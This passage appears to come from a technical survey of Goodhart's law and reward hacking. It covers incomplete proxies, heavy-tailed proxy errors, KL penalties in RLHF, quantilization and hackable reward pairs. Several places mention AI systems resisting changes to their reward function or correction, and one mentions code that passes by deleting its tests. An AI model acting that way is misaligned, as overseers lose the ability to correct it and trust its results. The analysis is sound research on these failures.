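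Combining the two remedies gives a stronger result. At each check, the person includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot freezes the rest. If utility and cost have suitably regular shapes, this process converges to the best possible state. Suppose the four attributes of the recommender system start at 1, 3, 5 and 8, for a total of 17, and each proxy includes at most two of them. The robot first evens out the 1 and the 8, using the little budget that remains, and the total rises to 19.5. It then evens out the 3 and one of the largest attributes, raising the total to 19.9, and further rounds bring it closer to 20.

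Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, which amounts to measuring true utility. How much this matters depends on why the proxy is incomplete. People may be able to use the remedy if they can recognize a problem when they see it, even if they couldn't have listed every possible problem beforehand, but it doesn't help if they can't observe the omitted attribute at all.

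### Why the list stays incomplete

These theorems assume that the proxy omits something, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on economics to explain why it would. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but economists and legal scholars have long held that people can almost never write one. The parties fail to foresee some situations, others are too expensive to describe, and some depend on facts that a court could not verify. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

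People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more. Updating a proxy is the same strategy, but the theorems leave out one of its difficulties. The first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the second, so a party who does well under the old terms has to be paid to give them up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful AI system might similarly resist a change to its reward function. The speed limit does not help if the person cannot make the change, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also say that their remedy depends on the robot not obstructing it.

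Incomplete contracts between people still work fairly well. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her way, although the contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke the vase, she would expect to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel bad. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reasons to avoid it. Theorem 1 applies to an optimizer that responds only to the proxy, and few employees are like that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some comparable way to consult laws and customs outside their reward function. They consider writing those customs into the reward function as impossible as writing a complete contract.

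### Paying for one task out of two

Economists had a proof of this kind three decades earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. In one of their examples, a contractor renovates a house, and the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail.

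The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how it is divided between finishing on time and attention to detail, so the owner can ask for some of each. If the owner adds a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor stops paying attention to detail altogether, because an hour spent on either task is equally tiring and only one earns the bonus. If the job is worthless without any attention to detail, then any bonus, however small, leaves the two of them worse off in total than the fixed wage did.

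That is a loss from the starting level. Adding an attribute to an incentive scheme can therefore do harm, because rewarding one of the two tasks is worse here than rewarding neither. Someone who repairs a proxy by adding whichever attributes are easiest to measure may make the outcome worse while others are still missing.

However, the result relies on the strong assumptions that the contractor is completely indifferent between the two tasks and that the unmeasured one is indispensable. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for a bonus is stronger if work on one task makes the other easier, as when teaching basic skills also helps a teacher to teach reasoning. They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker, who is paid by results, and the rest to another with a weaker incentive. This avoids the problem without a better measure, but only if the tasks can be divided between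 workers, unlike writing a research paper and making it original.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's approach to AI systems and reaches a much broader conclusion, that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among *N* dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, with the designer's goal driving the rest. Covered dimensions get weight from both sources, while uncovered ones get only the weight from the designer's goal, multiplied by 1 − λ.

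By Proposition 1, uncovered dimensions never get more effort than under the best allocation, and usually get less, and total quality is lower than it could have been. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only the first and weights it correctly. With a budget of 100 and λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 on the first dimension and 20 on the second. Total quality is 13.4, compared with 14.1 for an even split.

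This is a shortfall from the best possible outcome, which Neth calls ideal proxy loss. The proposition has no starting state, so it can't show that optimization made anything worse. In this model, an agent given a larger budget puts at least as much effort into every dimension as before. With a budget of 400, total quality in the example doubles to 26.8. Quality does fall if λ rises while the budget stays the same, dropping to 10.9 at λ = 0.9. But the proposition holds λ fixed, and a comparison with λ = 0 would begin from an agent that already shared the designer's goal completely. The paper's prediction that greater capability could reduce quality is part of its conjecture about agents that make their work harder to assess.

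Proposition 2 concerns agents that use software tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, as does each pair of tools that interact, so the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. Suppose one pair in ten interacts and the evaluation budget covers five checks per tool. With 10 tools, evaluators can check every dimension. With 100 tools they can check about 84 per cent, and with 1,000 tools about 10 per cent.

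The proposition depends mainly on the assumption about spending. The paper defends this assumption by noting that connecting each new tool costs about the same, while testing it against all the existing ones costs more and more. That is plausible, but it is a claim about budgets, and the proposition doesn't apply to a developer who pays for the extra tests.

The paper also concludes that the distortion gets worse as coverage falls, citing Proposition 1. This does not follow from the proposition, and a simple case contradicts it. The case has many equally valuable dimensions, with λ = 0.5 and square-root quality as before, and each covered dimension carries a reward equal to its true value. When the evaluation covers half the dimensions, the agent achieves 94.9 per cent of the best possible quality. When it covers one in a hundred, the agent achieves 99.5 per cent, because it divides most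 of its effort among uncovered dimensions according to the designer's goal. The paper's conclusion does hold if the total reward stays the same and becomes concentrated on fewer dimensions, in which case the agent achieves 89 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. The distortion therefore depends on how strongly the evaluation rewards the dimensions it covers, as well as how many it covers.

The number of scores also doesn't determine whether optimizing them causes distortion. A single score that equalled the true goal, as winning does in Go, would cause none. The paper argues that a single overall score would cover only one dimension and so leave nearly everything uncontrolled, but this doesn't hold for a score that equals the true goal.

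### What a complete specification would need

These proofs favour the missing-variable view. In each model, the optimizer does harm because the proxy omits something that competes for resources, and a proxy equal to the true goal would lead the optimizer to the best state. None of the proofs shows that a complete specification is impossible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that *J* is smaller than *L*, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* makes the corresponding assumption an axiom.

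The proofs are less encouraging about nearly complete specifications. Consider an extension of Neth's world with ten equally important attributes, each with the same cost formula as before, and a budget of 100. Each attribute starts at 3, for a total utility of 30, and the optimizer maximizes the sum of the attributes in the proxy.

| Attributes in the proxy | Final utility if omitted attributes can fall to 0 | Final utility if they can fall to −10 |
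|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.2 | −28.4 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 9.2 |
| 9 | 31.1 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 33.2 |

A proxy that includes nine of the ten attributes is enough to improve on the starting state if no attribute can fall below zero, but if attributes can fall to −10, the proxy must include all ten. Theorem 2 generalizes the right-hand column: under compactness, a proxy that includes 999 attributes out of 1,000 can still lead to disaster if the last one can fall far enough. The number of attributes included is therefore a poor guide to safety. Designers also need to know how much harm a fall in the omitted attributes could do, which is hard to estimate for an attribute that nobody has thought of.

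A proxy can also fail if it rewards every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. They prove that for any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, however little people value that state, some proxy of this kind leads the optimizer to it. The theorem doesn't establish how likely designers are to end up with that proxy.

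In Neth's world, the proxy's weights have to be badly wrong before the optimizer loses much utility. If the proxy gives beauty half its proper weight, the optimizer ends with a utility of 6.47, against a best possible 6.64. At a tenth of the proper weight, it ends at 5.05, below the starting level of 6 at (3, 3). At any weight below 1/19, it ends at (4.25, 0), the same point it reaches when the proxy omits beauty. These results assume that the optimizer reads each attribute without error, but a measure can include every attribute with the right weights and still be noisy.

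## Selecting on a noisy measure: why the tails matter

Whether a complete but noisy proxy fails under optimization depends largely on the tail of its error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### A bell-curve error

Suppose that the true goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, with variances of 4 and 1. Scores then have variance 5, four fifths of which comes from the goal, so an option's expected goal value is 0.8 times its score. An option that scores 10 has an expected goal value of 8, so its score is too high by 2 points on average. It is still a better choice than an option that scores 9, which has an expected goal value of 7.2.

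In the regressional type of failure, longer searches also keep improving the expected result. Whether there are ten options or a million, the option with the highest score has an expected goal value about 89 per cent as high as that of the best option available.

### A heavy-tailed error

Suppose the goal is normally distributed with variance 1 and the error follows a Pareto distribution of shape 2, which exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*². Among a million options, the best goal value is about 4.9, while the largest error is about 1,000. The top-scoring option therefore ranks first because of its error, and its goal value is probably close to average. With a hundred million options, the best goal value rises only to about 5.7, while the largest error rises to about 10,000.

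The table shows the expected goal of an option with a given score.

| Score | Expected goal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |

The expected goal value rises with the score up to a score of nearly 4, then falls back towards zero, the average for all options. Choosing the top scorer is therefore about as good as choosing at random, so proxy collapse here takes the goal value below its peak but not below its starting level.

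*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves for a broad class of distributions that the effect of selecting on a noisy measure depends on the tail of the error. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal does, the expected goal value of options scoring above a threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value rises without limit.

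El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal that is uniform between 0 and 1. With an exponential error, the expected goal rises and then levels off, at 0.90 if the average error is a tenth of the goal's range but at only 0.58 if the average error is as large as the range. With a power-law error, such as a Pareto, the expected goal rises and then falls back to the average, and among the top scorers a higher score even indicates a lower goal.

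For example, suppose the density of the error falls as *x*<sup>−3.5</sup> and we select options that score above 3. A worthless option needs an error above 3 to pass, while an option of value 1 needs an error above only 2. Under a power law, errors above a higher threshold also exceed it by more on average. The worthless options that pass therefore score 5 on average, compared with 4.33 for the options of value 1 that pass.

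El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case to derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, one can safely select the top 49 per cent, and with 0.99, the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The theorem behind the rule concerns very small errors, so the first figure is a rough extrapolation. In the bell-curve example, by contrast, the correlation is only 0.89 and no degree of selection does harm.

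The goal's own tail also matters. If both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, an extreme score usually means the option is extremely good. Proxies may therefore be safer for finding rare successes, such as outstanding inventions, as long as the errors are less extreme than the successes.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general result about best-of-n when the goal is bounded and the error is independent. As *n* grows, the goal approaches its maximum if the error is normal, levels off above the average if the error is Laplace, with exponential tails on both sides, and returns to the average if the error is heavy-tailed. A higher correlation between proxy and goal delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations suggested that with log-normal errors the goal rises, falls and then rises again. The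 theorem also covers log-normal errors, so the second rise, if it is real, can't last.

### Four grades of failure

Majka and El-Mhamdi place two more grades, benign and weak, between "no Goodhart" and strong. The table shows what happens in each grade as selection on the proxy becomes ever stricter.

| Grade | True goal | Correlation among the options selected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
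| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Falls to zero | Normal goal and error |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Not part of the definition | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not part of the definition | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest when the goal is low |

A vanishing correlation between score and goal is a poor sign of harm, as the benign grade shows. In the bell-curve example, the options above a high threshold have nearly equal scores, so the small differences between them are a poor guide to which is best. But their expected goal value still rises by 0.8 for every point added to the threshold.

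The weak grade covers both a goal that levels off and one that rises and then falls back to the average, so you can't tell from the grade whether the proxy collapsed. The meaning of "strong" has also changed between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used it for the fall back to the average, because further optimization does harm, whereas Majka and El-Mhamdi use it only for a goal that approaches its minimum.

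### When the error depends on the goal

If the error is independent of the goal, strong selection can at worst bring the goal back to its average value, the same as choosing at random. It can do worse only if the error depends on the goal.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is never negative and has mean 1, and bad options tend to have larger errors. The probability that an option with goal *g* has an error above *x* is exp(−*g*(*x*<sup>*b*−1</sup> − 1)), for *x* above 1. Across all options, the error then follows a power law, with a lighter tail for larger *b*. Among options with an error above *x*, the average goal is 1/*x*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. For errors above 10, that average is 0.01 when *b* = 3 and 0.001 when *b* = 4. The lighter tail does more harm here, so we can't predict the harm from the weight of the tail alone.

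El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the loss can be unlimited. In their construction, the error has the same mean and variance for every value of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal's value is lowest. A designer who checked only the average size of the errors would miss this difference.

Harm doesn't require heavy tails either. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normally distributed but vary most for bad options, best-of-n eventually selects bad options. In their simulations with this kind of error, results declined in four of six cases, and the largest decline took them below random selection. Rank accuracy, a standard measure of how well scores order the options, was still 0.83 in one of the failing cases.

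Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out roughly when this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose that a reward model's scores are normal for both kinds of answer, with a higher mean μ<sub>c</sub> for correct answers but a larger standard deviation σ<sub>w</sub> for wrong ones. The highest of *n* normal scores is about μ + σ√(2 ln *n*), so the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

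*n* = exp((μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / (2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²)).

If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5 and the means differ by 1, this is about 7 samples. With the same standard deviations and means that differ by 2, it is about 3,000. If the means differ by 2 but the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 80 trillion, too many to draw in practice. The same kind of defect can therefore ruin a small search or never matter.

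Dependence between goal and error is much less dangerous when the two are jointly normal. If the goal has variance 4, the error has variance 1, and their covariance is *c*, the expected goal per point of score is (4 + *c*)/(5 + 2*c*) at high scores. This is 0.71 for *c* = 1 and exactly 1 for *c* = −1. The ratio can be negative if the error varies more than the goal, but a negative ratio means that proxy and goal are negatively correlated even before selection, which anyone who compared them would notice.

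In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is standard normal and the error has mean zero at every value of the goal. The error's variance is 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Under strong selection the expected goal approaches 1, not zero as they say, because the best of the noisy options are the most likely to reach a high score. Their main point still holds, since the goal stops improving even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased.

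El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose error comes from a single wrong number. The system suggests content 100 times, adjusting each suggestion according to whether the user asks for more or less of some quality. The user's requests reflect both their real taste and what they have already seen. The proxy and the goal use the same formula and variables, but the proxy gives real taste a weight of 50 instead of the correct 5, so it underestimates how much past content shapes the requests. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best version scores 56,539 on the goal, while the version with the highest proxy score scores 986. Correcting the weight would have prevented this failure, but adding a variable would not.

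### Why a KL penalty does not protect against heavy tails

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches them to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model's starting policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

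For example, suppose the starting policy's rewards follow a Pareto distribution with an average of 2. A new policy behaves the same way 99.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives outputs with rewards above 1,000, which the starting policy gave once in a million times. These outputs have an average reward of 2,000, so the overall average rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.04. If instead five in every million of the new policy's outputs have rewards above a million, and the rest are as before, the average rises by the same amount and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00007. With normal rewards of variance 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

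The new policy almost always behaves like the old one, so if the high rewards come from error, its average performance on the true goal is about the same as before. Reducing KL divergence further doesn't help, because the policy can obtain larger rewards less often.

These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both reward and KL divergence grow. They consider the failure more likely if developers hold KL divergence at a fixed level, as some do. Limiting the reward would rule out the failure but could introduce a new error. For example, a trading system with a limited reward would have no incentive to avoid making a huge loss even larger.

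They also state that if the error is light-tailed and independent, relaxing the penalty raises an unbounded true goal without limit. This claim is too broad. Exponential errors are light-tailed under their definition, but if the goal is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, the average goal never exceeds 1 before the average reward becomes infinite.

### Measured tails

Designers usually can't measure a reward model's error, so researchers have mostly looked at the tail of its scores instead. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

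Since ordinary sampling rarely produces extreme cases, they also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses. Llama was so unlikely to produce this string that using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search found nothing like the Pareto example, where enormous rewards require little KL divergence, although it covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

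Widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), which therefore uses artificially heavy-tailed rewards in its experiments. The tail may also vary from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the shape of the score distribution for each prompt and adjusting how aggressively to select based on that estimate.

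Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but those errors may still depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why the true score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though reward models appear to have light tails.

Gui and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using tasks with checkable answers, which let them measure how often the highest-scoring responses are correct. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, they found few failures in the tail, all of them in code generation. In another test, the reward model Tulu scored up to 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. They found no statistically supported decline in accuracy when Tulu was given the question along with the answers. When it was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256.

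When Gui and colleagues kept the usual input format but masked the question, the decline nearly disappeared. So although the decline looks like a clear case of a missing variable, the lack of a question was not enough to cause it, and the unfamiliar format probably contributed.

Tests like these can't rule out failures that appear only when more samples are drawn. If a reward model is badly wrong about only one response in 100,000, the error can change the average result of best-of-64 by at most 0.064 per cent of the goal's range, but it could change the result of best-of-100,000 by up to 63 per cent. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extrapolating a rising curve past the number of samples tested.

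### What a better proxy buys

In the Pareto example, suppose designers add variables to the proxy until every error is a tenth of its former size. The proxy is then much more accurate for a typical option. But the largest error among a million options is about 100, while the highest goal value is still about 4.9, so the option with the highest score still ranks first because of its error.

Reducing the error tenfold does let them search harder. The largest error grows with the square root of the number of options, so it now takes a hundred times as many options to produce errors as large as before. With a heavier tail, of shape 1, it takes only ten times as many. Each such reduction moves the peak to a larger number of options but doesn't remove it, as the intrinsic view predicts.

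An addition would do more if it supplied an omitted attribute that caused all the extreme errors, such as whether a program passed its tests by deleting them. Including that attribute would thin the tail and might remove the peak altogether. The missing-variable view would then be right about that proxy. Designers can't tell from average accuracy which kind of improvement they have made, because the extreme errors are too rare to affect it much.

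The intrinsic view follows from these theorems only if we also assume that every finite specification of a complex goal leaves an error that is either heavy-tailed or largest for bad options. None of the theorems establishes this assumption.

### Choosing by the expected goal

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the disappointment in the bell-curve example the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses it should expect to be disappointed by that much.

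The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007), when the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) points out that the problem is excessive optimism about the chosen option, and the choice itself may be good.

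*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to start with a prior (a probability distribution for the true values), update it on the estimates using Bayes' rule, and then choose the option with the highest expected true value. In the bell-curve example, this means multiplying every score by 0.8. The choice stays the same, but the systematic disappointment disappears.

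When some scores are noisier than others, the option with the highest score may not be the best choice. If the goal has variance 4, an option that scores 10 with an error variance of 4 has an expected value of 5. An option that scores 7 with an error variance of 0.5 has an expected value of 6.2, so it is the better choice.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more extreme case. The goal is standard normal, and the error is +10 or −10 with equal probability. A score of 11 or −9 almost certainly means a goal of 1, so Bayes' rule removes nearly all the noise. With two options, choosing by the Bayes estimate instead of the raw score doubles the expected goal from 0.28 to 0.56.

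The remedy also works in the Pareto example if the decision maker knows both distributions. They will pass over the option that scores 1,000 and take one that scores a little under 4, with an expected goal value of about 1. Adding more options then can't do any harm. But the decision maker still can't identify the option worth 4.9, because many worse options have similar scores.

All this depends on the prior, including the assumed distribution of the errors. A decision maker who wrongly believes that the errors in the Pareto example are normal with mean zero and variance 1 will halve every score, value the top option at 500 and choose it, although its expected goal value is nearly zero. Experience with ordinary options may not correct the mistake, because the assumption matters most for errors that almost never occur.

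Demski and Garrabrant add that exact Bayesian calculations are often impractical, and that their guarantees hold only if the prior allows for the true state of affairs. They also doubt that a prior can anticipate problems with proposals that someone has "highly optimized to look good to that specific prior". An expected value computed from an imperfect prior is itself a proxy, and a strong optimizer will tend to find the options that the prior overvalues most.

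### Limiting the search

Another response is to select less strictly. Jessica Taylor proposed a method for this called quantilization, which *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes for a general audience. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction *f*, ranked by the proxy. With *f* = 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent.

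This makes any action at most 1/*f* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*f* times what it would be without selection. If the expected harm without selection is 0.001, picking from the top 1 per cent has an expected harm of at most 0.1. The bound requires no assumption about the tail of the error. Taylor showed that no method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

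A KL penalty gives no such guarantee, because it allows a policy to make a rare action far more likely as long as the action stays rare. In the example with rewards above 1,000, the new policy produced those outputs 5,000 times as often as the old one. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* notes that, even with heavy-tailed errors, capping how much more likely an action can become still yields a positive value for the true goal.

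A smaller *f* can make the outcome worse, however. In the Pareto example, picking at random from the top 10 per cent of options gives an expected goal of about 0.7, the top 1 per cent about 0.2, and the top 0.1 per cent about 0.06. A designer who could see only the scores would think that each step was an improvement. Demski and Garrabrant also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. They warn that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the same restraint when it builds a new agent. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes ten separate choices with *f* = 0.1, some sequences of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

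Maier and colleagues' argument for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI also depends on the tail of the error. Part of that error comes from training, because a model of finite size can't represent every solution, its training data are only a sample, and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution. They argue that nobody can measure the tail of the total error, because nobody can write down the true goal. They think this tail is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained. They conclude that developers should stop training early, with a safety margin, or restrict the size of models.

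They acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. Not knowing the tail's shape also isn't evidence that it is heavy, and the measurements on reward models are weak evidence that it isn't. Their argument is stronger as a case for caution, because they expect that a highly capable system pursuing the wrong goal would resist correction. Developers might then be unable to undo the failure that showed them the tail was heavy.

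The proposal also leaves open where to set the limit, which depends on the same unknown tail. In the bell-curve example, stopping at ten options instead of a million gives up about two thirds of the attainable gain and prevents no harm. In the Pareto example, the option chosen from a million is barely better than a random one.

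## When two reward functions can disagree without harm

The theorems about noisy measures treat optimization as choosing from a list of options. A reinforcement learning system instead changes its policy gradually to earn more reward, and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through. Researchers therefore ask whether a policy change that raises the proxy reward could ever lower the true reward.

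Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the question precise. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders. If *J*(π) is the expected reward of policy π, this means that for some π and π′

*J*<sub>true</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′).

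If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies of different true value.

In their example, a robot cleans some of the three rooms in a house, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. Any change that raises this proxy means at least one more rewarded room is cleaned and at most the kitchen is not, so the true total cannot fall. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

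Even a proxy that omits nothing can be hackable if its weights are wrong. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each room, while the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. The proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair becomes hackable because the attic and bedroom together score 2 on the proxy, against 1 for the kitchen, but are worth only 2.5.

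### Large sets of policies

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Unhackable pairs almost disappear once policies can involve chance. For example, when the proxy omits the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else earns 0.5 on average under both reward functions. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The two reward functions rank these robots in opposite orders, so the pair is now hackable.

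Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every environment with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with all the policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same reward.

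The proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is linear in these counts because it is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward. Each point in an open set of visit counts lies on one surface where the true reward is constant and another where the proxy is constant. If these surfaces cross, a wedge between them has a higher proxy and a lower true reward than the point, and the open set always contains part of that wedge. The pair can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide, in which case the two reward functions agree on every ranking or reverse every ranking.

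Looking only at good policies doesn't help, because the policies within any positive distance of the highest possible reward also contain an open set. So do the policies that are almost, but not completely, deterministic.

### Finite sets of policies

In a finite set, such as all deterministic policies, the wedge may contain no policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy then exists that neither copies the true ranking nor scores all policies equally. They find it by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so at the first tie the reward function differs from the true one but reverses no pair.

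*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The condition is needed because the theorem fails for a set of two policies. Any other reward function is equivalent to the true reward if it ranks the two in the same order, hackable if it ranks them in the opposite order, and trivial if it ranks them equally.

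Even the corrected theorem gives designers little practical help. The procedure starts from the true reward, which they don't have, and may produce a proxy that differs from the true reward by only one tie.

### A correct reward and a wrong world model

The same paper extends the question to systems that plan with a world model, meaning learned predictions of what each action leads to. It calls two world models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The earlier proof doesn't carry over because expected reward is not linear in the model's probabilities. The new proof compares the directions in which a small policy change raises expected reward fastest under each model. Unless those directions agree everywhere, some small change raises expected reward under one model and lowers it under the other. The result for rewards therefore also holds for world models, and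 Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 is a special case. As with Ashton's barometer, a system can go wrong even when its reward function is complete and correct.

The paper finds no matching guarantee for finite sets of policies, but its counterexample is less worrying than it sounds, because every possible world model ranks the policies correctly, however inaccurate its predictions. The example has three policies: one earns the reward in both states, one in only one state, and one in neither. The guarantee fails here because it requires an unexploitable model whose ranking differs from the true one, even if only by a tie.

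A more useful result ignores small disagreements. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most δ. Then the model and the world can't disagree about any two policies by more than ε in both directions, provided that the system plans over no more than

*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

steps. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. With a model a hundred times more accurate, it is 101. This resembles the intrinsic view, because every imperfect model has a horizon beyond which the guarantee ends. But the limit describes the worst model with a given error, and other models with the same error may stay safe for much longer.

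### Policies as points and rewards as directions

These theorems show that harmful changes exist, but not whether an optimizer makes them. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path an optimizer takes. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the deterministic policies. Since expected reward is linear in the counts, a reward function is a direction in this space. The angle between two directions, ignoring any part of a reward that no change of policy can affect, measures how much the reward functions differ. It is zero exactly when the two rank all policies identically.

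An optimizer that starts inside the polytope first moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true reward rises too. When the optimizer hits a face, it follows the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and that direction may lower the true reward. This can happen only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face.

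For example, suppose a system can give a long answer, a short answer or no answer. The proxy scores these 10, 9 and 0, while their true values are 4, 10 and 0. The system starts by choosing each a third of the time.

| Point on the path | Long | Short | None | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.33 | 4.67 |
| Path reaches a face | 53% | 47% | 0% | 9.53 | 6.84 |
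| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 4 |

The true reward rises as the system goes from not answering to answering, then falls below its starting level as long answers replace short ones. The angle between the two reward functions is 42°, and the proxy is only 5° from perpendicular to the face.

Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along such a path. The path therefore turns further from the proxy's original direction as optimization continues, and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

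### How often the true reward fell

To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff to avoid, branching trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each run they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They increased optimization pressure by making the policy less random.

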